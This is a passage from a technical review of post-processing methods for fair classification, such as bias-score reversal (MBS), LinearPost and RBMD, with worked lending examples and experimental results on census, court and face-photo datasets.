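The theorem assumes that the lender knows P(Y=1|X) and p(A|X) exactly, or p(Y,A|X) for equal opportunity and equalized odds. Real lenders have only estimates. A rule based on estimates still has the right form but may put people in the wrong order. The two models must also agree, meaning that the chance of repaying equals the chance of repaying and being in group 0 plus the chance of repaying and being in group 1. Chen and colleagues point out that their algorithm runs even if separately trained models break this condition, though the theorem no longer applies in that case.

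*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives some idea of how a poor outcome model affects lenders that know the group. In its method, errors in the score don't affect demographic parity, because the correction uses the actual distribution of scores in each group. The errors only reduce accuracy, by an amount limited by the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities.

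Tied scores are a separate problem because the theorem assumes that scores have a continuous distribution, so that no sizeable group falls exactly on the cut-off. In the five-type example from the discussion of bias scores, 200 applicants share the score of 12. Approving all of them removes the whole gap of 0.24, but with δ = 0.10 the lender needs to remove only 0.14. The most accurate solution is to approve each of the 200 with probability 7/12, which lowers accuracy by about 0.012, compared with 0.02 for approving them all.

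Xian and Zhao avoid ties by adding a tiny random number to the model's estimates at each decision. People on the cut-off then fall on one side or the other by chance. The extra loss of accuracy is proportional to the size of the noise, which can be very small.

This is mathematically sound, but about 117 of the 200 applicants get a loan and the other 83 are refused, even though their applications are identical. Nachum and Jiang call such classifiers capricious and exploitable, since an applicant who loses the draw can apply again. If this is a concern, Xian and Zhao suggest leaving out the noise and settling for an approximate result. In the example, that means approving all 200 and accepting the full 0.02. Ties should be rare if the inputs include finely measured quantities such as income, and common if the inputs are only a few tick boxes.

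### Is accuracy the right target?

Accuracy weights a bad loan and a missed good one equally. Few lenders would agree with this assumption, but it is easy to relax. Menon and Williamson's formula works for any cost parameter c, and *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* extends its parity result in the same way. The base threshold changes from 1/2 to c, the personal threshold becomes c + d(X)/(2t), and the loss from reversing a decision changes from η to 2|q − c|.

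But the lender has to recalculate the scores. If it approves only people with at least an 82% chance of repaying, an applicant at 80% is a borderline refusal, and reversing that decision costs the lender almost nothing. With a score based on plain accuracy, the same applicant would count as a fairly safe approval, with η = 0.60, and would be far down the list of decisions to reverse.

Changing c doesn't help if the recorded outcomes are distorted, because the "optimal" classifier is the one that reproduces the distortion most closely within the tolerance.

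*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that a lender can also reach the optimum during training, by penalizing errors differently for each person. The penalty is c + Q(X) for wrongly approving someone and 1 − c − Q(X) for wrongly refusing them, where Q(X) is the amount by which a correction after training would shift the threshold. In theory, then, training and correcting can lead to the same classifier, but whether they do in practice depends on the base model.

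### Correcting afterwards or training fairly

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which correction after training fails badly. X, A and Y each take the value 0 or 1, and half of all people have Y = 1. In one version, A matches Y for 95% of people and X matches Y for 90%. The most accurate classifier outputs A, so it approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is wrong 5% of the time.

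A correction that uses only this decision and the person's group gets the same information from both. It can equalize the odds only by ignoring both and treating everyone alike, which makes it wrong half the time. Yet a classifier that used X alone would satisfy equalized odds perfectly and be wrong only 10% of the time.

The problem is that the base model outputs only a yes or no, without the probability behind it. The true chance that Y = 1 in group 1 is about 99% if X = 1 and 68% if X = 0. In group 0 it is about 32% and 1%. Applying a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 to these probabilities gives exactly the classifier that uses X alone. This fits Hardt and colleagues' proof that group thresholds are optimal when the score is optimal.

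Woodworth and colleagues give a second version that is harder to dismiss. If the base model is limited to one input, it uses A, and then even its probabilities don't depend on X. They conclude that developers have to build fairness into training. But they also prove that finding the best fair classifier during training is computationally intractable in general, so they propose a weaker criterion.

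In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested how often this happens with real data by training 11,000 models, using five large datasets from a US census survey and one on medical expenditure. They trained 1,000 models on each census dataset, covering 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.

Cruz and Hardt thought that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-hoc correction in two ways. Researchers usually required the correction to close the equalized odds gap completely while allowing other methods to leave part of it, and they often compared methods built on base models of different quality. To address the second problem, Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses new group thresholds only to maximize accuracy. This shows how good the model's underlying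 scores are. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores and corrected it to each level of the gap. The corrected versions of this one model matched or beat all the other models.

They suggest that the counterexamples didn't turn up because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably produce nearly Bayes-optimal scores on tables of this kind. They didn't test images or text. The winning scores can also come from a model trained with a fairness method, so such methods can still be useful, but the result supports judging them by their scores and setting the final thresholds afterwards.

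According to Xian and Zhao's summary of *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris et al., 2022), correcting a base model after training does as well as fair training over a given family of models if the base model is multicalibrated with respect to that family. Roughly, this means that its probabilities match the true frequencies within every subset of people that the family can pick out.

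The one-input model in the counterexample fails this test. It gives everyone in group 1 a 95% chance, although the true chance is 68% for those with X = 0. In an experiment on census data from Pennsylvania, the correction also performed well on top of ordinary gradient-boosted trees, which are not guaranteed to be multicalibrated.

Woodworth and colleagues are right that correction can be much worse, but there is little sign that it is for tabular data and a well-trained model. Their counterexample may affect a bias-score correction slightly less, since its attribute predictor uses all the inputs again and can pick up information that the base model did not use. But the correction still takes η from the base model, so a bad η makes the ranking unreliable.

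Cruz and Hardt's thresholds require each person's recorded race. At the same tolerance, the best correction that uses the group is at least as accurate as the best one that doesn't, because anyone who knows the group can ignore it and use any attribute-blind classifier. If an attribute-blind method is more accurate in a comparison at equal gaps, either the attribute-aware method fell short of its own optimum or the difference is due to chance.

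In the five-type example, closing the gap without the attribute loses 20 correct decisions per 1,000 applicants, partly because 40 of the 200 extra approvals go to the group that is already ahead. If the lender knew each applicant's group, and this didn't help it predict who repays, it could close the gap by approving 120 more members of group 1 and lose only 12 correct decisions.

The difference can get much larger when the tolerance δ is strict. Hou and Zhang show that if the lender knows the group, the weight λ, which is the accuracy lost for the last bit of gap removed, stays below a fixed limit however small δ becomes. If the lender doesn't, then for any δ there are populations in which λ is of order 1/δ.

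## Bias scores as features: the MBS algorithm and its results

The optimality theorem requires true probabilities, which no lender has. Chen and colleagues' method, Modification with Bias Scores (MBS), uses estimates instead, then draws on data about people whose groups and outcomes are recorded to work out which decisions to reverse.

The lender computes an estimated bias score for each applicant from the outputs of its base classifier and attribute predictor, and from each group's share of the training data. MBS then uses the score as a feature, or input, for a second, very small classifier that decides whether to reverse the base decision. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, this second classifier has one input and one adjustable number, the threshold t. For equalized odds, it has two inputs, and the lender has to find a straight line that separates the decisions to reverse from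 the decisions to keep.

The lender chooses the threshold or the line using a validation set of people who were kept out of training and whose groups and outcomes are on record. It tries many candidates on this set, discards those that leave a gap above the tolerance δ, and keeps the most accurate of the rest.

### Fitting the rule or calculating it

Chen and colleagues contrast this with methods that calculate the weights from a formula, and give two examples. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* uses the pair of group thresholds that the theorem gives when the lender knows the attribute. The only unknown is t, which a simple search can find, for instance by repeatedly halving an interval until the gap in the data equals δ. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* finds its weights by minimizing a function over people whose groups are known. This step doesn't require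 their outcomes. Chen and colleagues argue that errors in the estimated probabilities affect the gap less in MBS because it fits its rule to labelled data.

That isn't much of an argument against these two methods. Both of them also use people's recorded groups when they set the thresholds, so they have the same protection. (Both also need each person's group at decision time, which is a better reason to prefer MBS.)

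The argument is stronger against Xian and Zhao, whose method, like MBS, can work without the attribute at decision time. They calculate the weights from predicted group probabilities rather than recorded groups. Suppose the attribute predictor gives some set of applicants a 70% chance of being in group 1 when only 60% of them are. The calculation then overestimates how far approving them closes the gap, and nothing in the procedure corrects the mistake. Xian and Zhao recommend calibrating the predictor on extra labelled data if the tolerance is strict. Using predictions does let them calculate the weights from unlabelled applications, and most organisations have far more of those than labelled ones.

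*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) extends the formula approach to cases where the attribute is unavailable at decision time. Zeng and colleagues list the lack of an explicit formula as a limitation of Chen and colleagues' work. For a single gap, the lack of a formula matters little in practice, since both approaches end in a search for one number.

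### One sweep for demographic parity

Suppose group 0 is ahead. The lender computes a bias score for everyone in the validation set and sorts them from highest score to lowest. It then goes down the list, reversing one more decision at each step and recording the new gap and accuracy.

This example uses an invented validation set of ten applicants, five in each group. The base classifier approves four people in group 0 and two in group 1, a gap of 0.40 in approval rates. It decides seven of the ten cases correctly. The table shows the six applicants with the highest scores, and the reversals are cumulative from row to row.

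| Score | Base decision | Recorded group | Recorded outcome | Gap after reversal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Refuse | 1 | Defaulted | 0.20 | 6 |
| 11 | Refuse | 0 | Repaid | 0.40 | 7 |
| 9 | Approve | 0 | Defaulted | 0.20 | 8 |
| 6 | Refuse | 1 | Defaulted | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | Approve | 0 | Repaid | 0.20 | 6 |
| 2 | Approve | 0 | Repaid | 0.40 | 5 |

If the tolerance is 0.10, only the fourth row qualifies, so the lender reverses the top four decisions. If the tolerance is 0.20, four rows qualify, and the lender picks the third because it has the most correct decisions.

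In the second row, the attribute predictor wrongly estimated that the applicant had an above-average chance of being in group 1, so the refusal got a positive score. The applicant is recorded in group 0, so approving them widens the gap. The sweep accounts for this error because it counts recorded groups.

With a tolerance of 0.20, eight of the ten corrected decisions are right, compared with seven of the original ones. If the probabilities were exact, a reversal could raise accuracy only by chance. With only ten people, chance is the most likely explanation, so the lender shouldn't expect the same improvement among new applicants.

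The sweep is fast because each step changes one person's decision, so updating the gap and the accuracy takes a small, fixed amount of work. Sorting takes longest, so the total time for N people grows in proportion to N log N. One sweep also gives the best threshold for every tolerance, whereas a method that imposes fairness during training has to train a new model for each.

As printed, the algorithm sorts in ascending order even though it starts from the highest score, and it covers only the case where group 0 is ahead. If group 1 is ahead, the lender has to swap the labels or start from the other end.

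Ties are a bigger problem. The algorithm reverses decisions for tied applicants one at a time, but a threshold can't separate them. In the five-type example, it would settle on a threshold of 12 while going through the 200 people who score exactly 12. The final rule reverses decisions only for scores above the threshold, so it would reverse none and leave the gap unchanged. A working version should handle tied applicants together.

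In an early version of their paper, Chen and colleagues also warned that there may be no threshold that meets the tolerance on the validation data, though this never happened in their experiments. In a tiny sample, for example, with five people in one group and four in the other, the two approval rates can only match at 0% or 100%.

### A line for equalized odds

For equalized odds, the lender plots everyone in the validation set by their two bias scores and looks for the best dividing line.

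Infinitely many lines are possible, but the lender only needs to try those that pass through two of the points, because any other line can be shifted and rotated until it touches two points without any other point changing sides. With N people, there are about N²/2 such lines, and checking each line requires going through all N people, so the running time grows with N³. Chen and colleagues reduce this by drawing lines only through pairs of points from a random sample of M. For the Adult census data, they used 3,000 of the 5,000 validation records, which still gives about 4.5 million lines and more than 22 billion checks.

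The paper also gives a faster version, in which the lender fixes K directions evenly spaced around a circle. Each direction sets the relative weight of the two scores and so combines them into one, and the lender can then sweep a threshold as it does for parity. The running time is proportional to K·N log N, which is a few million steps for 100 directions and 5,000 people. The best line may fall between two of the directions, but with enough of them the difference should be small.

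Neither version scales well to many gaps. Xian and Zhao call the search for weights heuristic and note that its running time is exponential in the number of constraints. Equalized odds for both sex and race involves four gaps, so the lender would have to try surfaces through four points at a time, and a sample of just 600 points contains more than five billion sets of four. Xian and Zhao solve a linear program instead. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers such combinations of constraints, but their experiments never involve more than two gaps.

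### What the lender needs, and when

| | To set up the correction | To decide about a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, X | Yes | Yes |
| A base classifier that gives probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| An attribute predictor | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded groups | Yes | No |
| Recorded outcomes | Yes | No |

The base classifier has to output a probability, not just "approve" or "refuse", because η depends on that probability. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the attribute predictor has to estimate the probability of each of the four combinations of group and outcome.

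The lender doesn't have to train the attribute predictor itself. Chen and colleagues allow it to use one that somebody else trained on similar data, in which case the lender needs recorded groups only for its validation set. McConvey and colleagues needed even less data when they adapted MBS for a college that buys its risk scores. They estimated each student's group from the risk score alone, so they could choose the threshold using only scores, groups and outcomes, without the college's full student records or access to the supplier's model.

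Recorded outcomes can be hard to get. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its validation set will have too few applicants of the kind it used to refuse. Those are often the people whose refusals MBS would reverse.

### Results on census and court records

Chen and colleagues tested MBS on three datasets, with tolerances of 10%, 5% and 1%, and averaged three runs of every method.

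Two of the datasets, Adult and COMPAS, are tables. Adult contains census records on income, used here with 108 inputs and with sex as the sensitive attribute. It has 30,000 people for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,222 for testing. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, with 3,166 people for training and 1,056 each for validation and testing. The task is to predict reoffending from nine inputs, such as age and criminal history, and the sensitive attribute is race. The base models were small neural networks.

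Chen and colleagues compared MBS with three other methods on these tables. Zafar and colleagues' method adds a fairness constraint during training. The other two, by Hardt and colleagues for equalized odds and by Jiang and colleagues for parity, correct a trained model but use each person's true group at decision time. Chen and colleagues say that neither of these two lets the user adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy, so each gives a single result, while MBS gives one for every tolerance.

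On Adult, MBS was more accurate than Zafar and colleagues' method at similar fairness gaps, for both parity and equalized odds. In the parity test, MBS's gaps on the test data were below or close to the tolerance. All three methods had accuracies between roughly 80% and 83% in that test, so the choice of method made no large difference there.

On COMPAS, MBS still did better than Zafar and colleagues' method but worse than Jiang and colleagues', which uses the defendant's race. Accuracy dropped sharply as the tolerance tightened, and the gap on the test data was often well above the tolerance.

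Chen and colleagues blame the small dataset. With only 3,166 training records, the attribute predictor and the outcome model both give rough probabilities, so the bias scores can rank people in the wrong order. A method that uses the true group avoids the attribute predictor's errors, but not the outcome model's.

The second problem is the small validation set, and better models wouldn't solve it. Suppose the 1,056 people in the COMPAS validation set divide evenly into two groups, and about half of each group get a positive decision. The measured gap between the groups then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a threshold that seems to leave a gap of 1 point could easily leave one of 5. With 5,000 people, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The error is larger for equalized odds, because each comparison uses only people with the same outcome. If outcomes are also evenly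 split, the standard error on the COMPAS validation set is over 4 points.

The COMPAS test set is just as small, at 1,056 people, so some of the excess gap may be error in the final measurement. A measured gap of 5% doesn't prove that the correction missed the 1% tolerance.

### How far the gap can exceed the tolerance

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true gap exceeds δ by no more than a constant times √(log N / N), where N is the size of the validation set. Increasing N from 1,056 people to 5,000 roughly halves this limit. The limit on lost accuracy has a similar term, plus one that grows with the square root of the average error in the estimated probabilities.

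Errors in the two models therefore reduce accuracy but don't affect the limit on the gap. This is the main benefit of fitting the rule to people whose groups are recorded. A bad attribute predictor makes the correction reduce accuracy more, but the lender can still measure the gap on its validation set.

The accuracy part of the proof assumes that everyone's η is above some fixed minimum, so nobody is close to the decision boundary. This is awkward because, in practice, people close to the boundary tend to have the largest scores, and MBS reverses their decisions first. The part about the gap relies on safer assumptions, mainly that the rule meets the tolerance on the validation data and that the groups aren't too small. Xian and Zhao prove a similar limit for their own method, in which the possible excess is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. For equalized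 odds, that group might be the members of a minority who defaulted, so even a large validation set may contain very few of them.

### Results on photographs

The third dataset, CelebA, has about 200,000 photographs of faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Chen and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18, to predict "Attractive", "Big Nose" or "Bags Under Eyes". The sensitive attribute was either "Male" or "Young", which makes six tasks. Some of the labels treated as true outcomes are plainly matters of opinion, so the experiment is more a test of the algorithm than of a realistic decision.

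This comparison also included a method by Park and colleagues, which changes how the network learns to represent faces and was designed for this kind of task. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the equalized odds gap on the test data, both in percent.

| Task | Uncorrected | MBS, δ = 10 | MBS, δ = 5 | MBS, δ = 1 | Hardt and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
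| Attractive, by sex | 81.9 / 23.8 | 80.9 / 6.7 | 80.1 / 2.2 | 79.3 / 4.0 | 71.7 / 3.8 | 79.1 / 6.5 |
| Attractive, by age | 82.0 / 24.7 | 79.7 / 10.9 | 78.2 / 6.6 | 76.9 / 2.0 | 71.4 / 3.4 | 79.1 / 12.4 |
| Big Nose, by sex | 84.1 / 44.9 | 83.5 / 8.4 | 83.3 / 4.3 | 83.2 / 1.7 | 78.2 / 0.5 | 82.9 / 5.0 |
| Big Nose, by age | 84.5 / 21.0 | 84.3 / 10.6 | 84.2 / 4.1 | 83.6 / 2.4 | 80.1 / 1.3 | 84.1 / 4.8 |
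| Bags Under Eyes, by sex | 85.2 / 19.0 | 85.0 / 8.2 | 84.7 / 5.6 | 83.1 / 1.7 | 80.2 / 1.7 | 83.4 / 3.0 |
| Bags Under Eyes, by age | 85.6 / 13.7 | 85.1 / 9.5 | 85.1 / 5.4 | 83.6 / 1.8 | 81.7 / 1.6 | 83.5 / 1.6 |

The best result was for "Big Nose" by sex, where MBS cut the gap from 44.9% to 1.7% and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Accuracy fell most for "Attractive" by age, by about five points at the strictest tolerance.

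Removing the last few points of a gap can also reduce accuracy more than removing all the rest. For "Bags Under Eyes" by sex, reducing the gap from 19.0% to 5.6% lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and reducing it further to 1.7% lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under the best possible trade-off, the loss of accuracy never shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

In four of the six tasks, at least one MBS setting beat Park and colleagues' method on both accuracy and the gap. In the two "Bags Under Eyes" tasks, neither method was better on both. The comparison favours MBS a little, because it gets three attempts at each task and Park and colleagues' method gets one. Some wins are also very small. For "Big Nose" by age, MBS is ahead by 0.1 points of accuracy, and the standard error of Park and colleagues' figure is 0.5. Still, MBS adjusts the outputs of an ordinary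 network, so matching a specialised training method is a good result.

### Missing a tolerance of 1%

With δ = 1, MBS always met the 1% tolerance on the validation photographs, where the average gaps were between 0.7% and 1.0%. On the test photographs, the gap exceeded 1% in all six tasks, ranging from 1.7% to 4.0%. The test gap exceeded the looser tolerances in fewer tasks, three at δ = 5 and two at δ = 10.

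Part of the reason is that a gap can't be negative. If the true gap is around 5%, random differences between two sets of photographs will make the measured gap too small about as often as too large, but if it is almost zero, random differences in either direction will make it larger. The equalized odds gap is also the larger of two differences, which raises the measured value further. Anyone who sets a tolerance of 1% will probably miss it on new data unless the validation and test sets are both very big.

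For "Attractive" by sex, tightening the tolerance δ from 5% to 1% lowered accuracy and, unexpectedly, nearly doubled the test gap, from 2.2% to 4.0%. The most likely explanation is a difference between the validation and test photographs. Before any correction, the gap was 26.8% in validation and 23.8% in testing, and at δ = 10 and δ = 5 the test gap was again about 3 points lower than the validation gap. At δ = 1 the validation gap was only 0.7%, so a shift of 3 points would go past zero and put the other sex ahead. This reversal is a guess, because the published gaps have no signs. But the method of Hardt and colleagues, which uses everyone's true sex, also had a larger gap in testing (3.8%) than in validation (0.5%) on this task, so the bias scores probably have little to do with the increase.

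The standard errors that Chen and colleagues publish, such as only 0.4 points for the 4.0% gap, don't reflect this problem because all three runs used CelebA's standard training, validation and test split. Any peculiarity of the validation set therefore affects all three runs equally.

A lender that has to keep its gap below 5% should aim for a smaller gap on its validation data and check the result on another labelled set. With 5,000 validation records and the even split assumed above, a margin of two standard errors is about 3 percentage points, so the lender would aim for 2%. With COMPAS's 1,056 records, the margin is about 6 points, which exceeds the 5% limit, so no choice of threshold could give the lender much assurance.

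### Why seeing the attribute didn't help

The method of Hardt and colleagues uses the true sex or age label for every photograph, but it lost more accuracy than MBS in every task. For predicting "Attractive" with sex as the sensitive attribute, it lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 71.7%, while MBS at δ = 1 reached 79.3% with almost the same test gap. Knowing the attribute can't make the best possible correction worse, so the version that Chen and colleagues ran must have been well short of the optimum.

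The paper doesn't specify which version of Hardt and colleagues' method it used. One version adjusts the model's score, and the other adjusts only its yes-or-no decisions. Hardt and colleagues point out that a score can carry more information than a decision, so adjusting it should give better results. The ten-point loss probably comes from the decision-only version, which can't distinguish a borderline face from a clear one and has to reverse decisions at random within each group.

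The five-type lending example shows how much this can matter. To close the parity gap, the lender loses 20 correct decisions with bias scores, and 12 if it knows everyone's group and chance of repaying. If it sees only groups and decisions, it has to draw the 120 extra approvals at random from the 260 refused members of group 1. Of those 260, 100 are type e, who have only a 10% chance of repaying, and the lender loses about 44 correct decisions on average.

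Either version is also limited by the group that the model predicts worst. Both versions aim for exactly equal error rates, while MBS may leave a gap of up to δ. Cruz and Hardt objected to comparisons with this kind of mismatch, but the mismatch can't explain much here, because the methods had nearly equal test gaps when predicting "Attractive" with sex as the sensitive attribute.

The CelebA results are good evidence that MBS can correct an image classifier without the sensitive attribute, but they don't show that knowing the attribute would help little. To show that, Chen and colleagues would have had to compare MBS with group thresholds on the network's scores, set to the same tolerance. On COMPAS, where the attribute was harder to predict, a method that had access to it performed better than MBS.

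## Other corrections that do not need the attribute at decision time

MBS corrects only yes-or-no decisions, and its search for weights slows down sharply with more than one or two gaps. Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, has neither limit. Other researchers have built attribute-blind corrections for predicted numbers, such as a student's grade average, and others that aim to change as few decisions as possible.

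### A charge on each possible output

LinearPost compares every possible output for each person, because a score for reversing a prediction is only enough when there are two outputs, such as approving or refusing a loan. If a system sorts biographies into 28 occupations, each prediction has 27 alternatives, and the score doesn't show which one to choose.

Let R(x, y) be the chance that output y is wrong for a person with inputs x, and let g(x, k) be the estimated chance that the person belongs to group k. LinearPost gives the person the output with the smallest total:

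R(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) · w(y, k).

The weight w(y, k) is a penalty for giving output y to a member of group k. It is positive if the group would otherwise get that output too often, and negative if the group would get it too rarely. Since the system doesn't know the person's group, it multiplies each group's penalty by the probability that the person belongs to that group, then adds up the results. If every weight is zero, the person gets the most likely output.

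Suppose a biography has a 48% chance of describing a nurse, a 42% chance of describing a surgeon, and an 80% chance of describing a woman. Without a correction, the system outputs "nurse". Now suppose the charge for "surgeon" is −0.15 for women and +0.15 for men, and the other occupations carry no charge. The total for "surgeon" is its 0.58 chance of being wrong plus the average charge, which gives 0.58 − 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.49. The total for "nurse" is 0.52, so the system now outputs "surgeon", which has the lower total.

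For two classes and demographic parity, this is the personal threshold again. If q is the chance of repaying, approval has the smaller total exactly when

q > Σₐ g(x, a) · tₐ, where tₐ = ½[1 + w(1, a) − w(0, a)].

Xian and Zhao print the two weights in tₐ swapped, which contradicts their own rule. In the five-type lending example, a charge of 0.2 for approving members of group 0 and −0.2 for members of group 1 gives thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40. People of type d have a 45% chance of repaying and a 20% chance of being in group 0, so the total for approving them is 0.55 + 0.04 − 0.16 = 0.43, and the total for refusing them is 0.45. The lender therefore approves them and keeps its decisions on the other four types, the same result as with bias scores.

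### Finding the weights with a linear program

To find the weights, LinearPost takes a set of people and chooses π(x, y), the probability of giving each person each output. It minimizes the average of

Σᵧ R(x, y) · π(x, y)

under two sets of constraints. Each person's probabilities must add up to one, and for every output y and group k,

| average of [g(x, k)/Pr(k)] · π(x, y) − cᵧ | ≤ δ/2.

The average in this constraint is the estimated rate at which group k gets output y. It counts each person towards each group in proportion to the predicted probability, so this step needs neither recorded groups nor recorded outcomes. The program also chooses the centre cᵧ. If every group's rate is within δ/2 of the same centre, no two groups' rates can differ by more than δ. With five groups, this takes five comparisons for each output instead of the ten needed to compare every pair.

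The objective and constraints are linear in π and cᵧ, so standard software can solve the problem. The solver also returns a dual value for each fairness constraint, which is the rate at which the average risk would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. Dividing these values by the groups' shares of the population gives the weights, apart from the sign. The developer solves the problem once, and after that each new person's decision requires only the formula.

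The search in MBS grows exponentially with the number of gaps, but each extra gap adds only a few constraints to the linear program. The number of groups can still grow too fast. Protecting every combination of five yes-or-no attributes creates 32 groups, and Xian and Zhao leave a faster method for such cases to future work.

They timed this step on four datasets. They used ACSIncome, a much larger successor to the Adult census data, once with two income brackets and once with five. Another dataset contains biographies labeled with job titles and gender.

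| Dataset | People used to find the weights | Outputs | Groups | Seconds, parity | Seconds, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,847 | 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Adult | 17,095 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ACSIncome, two brackets | 116,515 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| ACSIncome, five brackets | 116,515 | 5 | 5 | 16–18 | 77–88 |
| Biographies | 55,080 | 28 | 2 | 39 | 2,826 |

Correcting for equalized odds on the biographies took 47 minutes because it involves 3,136 fairness constraints, which compare how often the two genders get each of 28 outputs within each of 28 true occupations.

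### LinearPost against its rivals

On the same datasets, Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with MBS and with FairProjection, which changes a model's probabilities only as much as needed to satisfy the fairness limits. They also tested two methods that act during training. Reductions combines many classifiers trained with different penalties. The other method trains a neural network against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group.

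LinearPost gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness among the post-hoc methods in most cases, especially with more than two outputs, where MBS doesn't apply. FairProjection ran out of memory on equalized odds for the tasks with five and 28 outputs. The two training methods sometimes reached higher accuracy, but usually couldn't make the fairness gaps as small.

On yes-or-no tasks, MBS could reach smaller gaps than LinearPost, which Xian and Zhao attribute to MBS's search on labelled data. They publish the accuracies and gaps only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was. MBS also took much longer, even with a cap of 5,000 candidate combinations.

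The comparison also doesn't measure how well LinearPost works without labels. MBS requires labels, so Xian and Zhao gave every method the same data and used the labels to calibrate LinearPost's predictors before correcting. In separate runs without calibration, the gaps were often larger or the accuracy lower, though not on every dataset. Giving the model the true attribute usually made smaller gaps possible. As with MBS, a very strict tolerance on the fitting data didn't always produce an equally small gap on new data.

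*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* uses a similar weighted sum of group probabilities for yes-or-no decisions, and covers criteria that LinearPost doesn't. One is accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. In the first table of 100 applicants per group, the lender makes 20 mistakes in group 0 and 22 in group 1, so it is close to accuracy parity even though the true positive rates differ by 0.20. The method can also limit the ratio of a group's approval rate to the overall rate, instead of the difference between them.

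### Changing as few decisions as possible

An organisation may want to limit the number of changes as a goal in itself. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of insurers, whose experts check a pricing model carefully before anyone uses it, so every change undoes some of that checking.

Reversing the fewest decisions does not always lose the least accuracy. To close a parity gap with the fewest reversals, the lender would ignore its confidence η and reverse the decisions with the largest effect f. In the five-type example, types a and d have the same f, so a lender that only counted reversals would have no reason to prefer approving type d to refusing type a, which loses eight times as much accuracy.

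Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore include both goals. Their method, Ratio-Based Model Debiasing (RBMD), multiplies the logit of the base model's score by a number r(x). The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive above 50% and negative below. If the base score is 0.55, r = 2 raises it to 0.60 and r = 0.5 lowers it to about 0.525, and neither changes the decision. With r = −1, the score becomes 0.45 and the decision flips.

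A small neural network learns r(x) from the ordinary inputs. Its training combines three aims:

- The corrected scores should predict the recorded outcomes.
- An adversary should be unable to guess the group from the corrected scores.
- r should stay close to 1, with a penalty of (r − 1)² for each person.

Only a negative r reverses a decision, so every reversal adds more than 1 to the penalty, even for someone right on the borderline. The penalty also discourages score changes that don't reverse the decision, which might not matter to a developer who only counts reversals.

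RBMD needs recorded groups and outcomes for training, but no separate attribute predictor. It has no formal guarantee. The developer can't set a tolerance directly, so they have to train versions with different penalties and measure the gap in each.

The experiments used COMPAS and Law School, a dataset of US law students, with race as the sensitive attribute and demographic parity as the fairness criterion. The base model was a logistic regression. RBMD had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than LinearPost on Law School and about the same on COMPAS. A version of LinearPost that used each person's race beat RBMD on both datasets.

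Di Gennaro and colleagues grouped the trained models by accuracy and fairness so that they could compare the number of changes between similar models. RBMD changed a smaller share of predictions than its competitors in every group they compared. A simple decision tree could also describe the people affected more accurately for RBMD than for the other methods, which suggests that RBMD's changes fall in fewer, better-defined parts of the population. That would help an organisation explain the changes.

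The Law School result is consistent with the optimality theorem. With exact probabilities, no attribute-blind correction could be more accurate than LinearPost at the same difference in approval rates. RBMD's lead probably comes from errors in the estimated probabilities, since its network is trained on the inputs and outcomes again and can learn patterns that a logistic regression did not capture. Each setting had only three runs, so chance may also have contributed.

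A developer who wants a firm limit on changes to an existing classifier's decisions can use a method from Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*. They cap the share of decisions that differ from the classifier's, and treat this cap as another linear constraint alongside the fairness limits. For a lender correcting a single gap, the cap adds a constant μ to the penalty for each reversal, so the bias score changes from f/η to f/(η + μ).

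This deals with a weakness of the original score, which was 20 for the applicant with f = 0.04 and η = 0.002 even though reversing the decision about him would hardly affect the gap. With μ = 0.1, his score falls to 0.4, while type d's falls only from 12 to 6.

The same framework lets a system decline to decide, so a lender could refer a limited share of applicants to a loan officer. Like LinearPost, it adds weighted constraint penalties to each output's risk, but it then draws the output at random, giving outputs with smaller totals a higher probability. Chzhen and colleagues bound both the loss and the constraint violations for a finite sample, and the bounds depend on how good the estimated probabilities are.

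### When the output is a number

When a model predicts a number, such as a student's grade average, there is no yes-or-no decision to reverse. Demographic parity then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. In *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri (2024) turn this into a classification problem with many classes by limiting predictions to evenly spaced values. Each group must get each value at nearly the same rate as the whole population.

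Let m(x) be the ordinary prediction for a person. The total for grid value v is

(m(x) − v)² + Σₛ w(v, s) · [p(A=s|X)/Pr(A=s) − 1].

The first term grows as v moves away from the ordinary prediction. The second adds a penalty for each group, which applies in full to people who are much more likely than average to belong to that group. The system draws a value from the grid at random, strongly favouring values for which the two terms have a small sum. Because the draw is random, two students with identical records can get different predictions.

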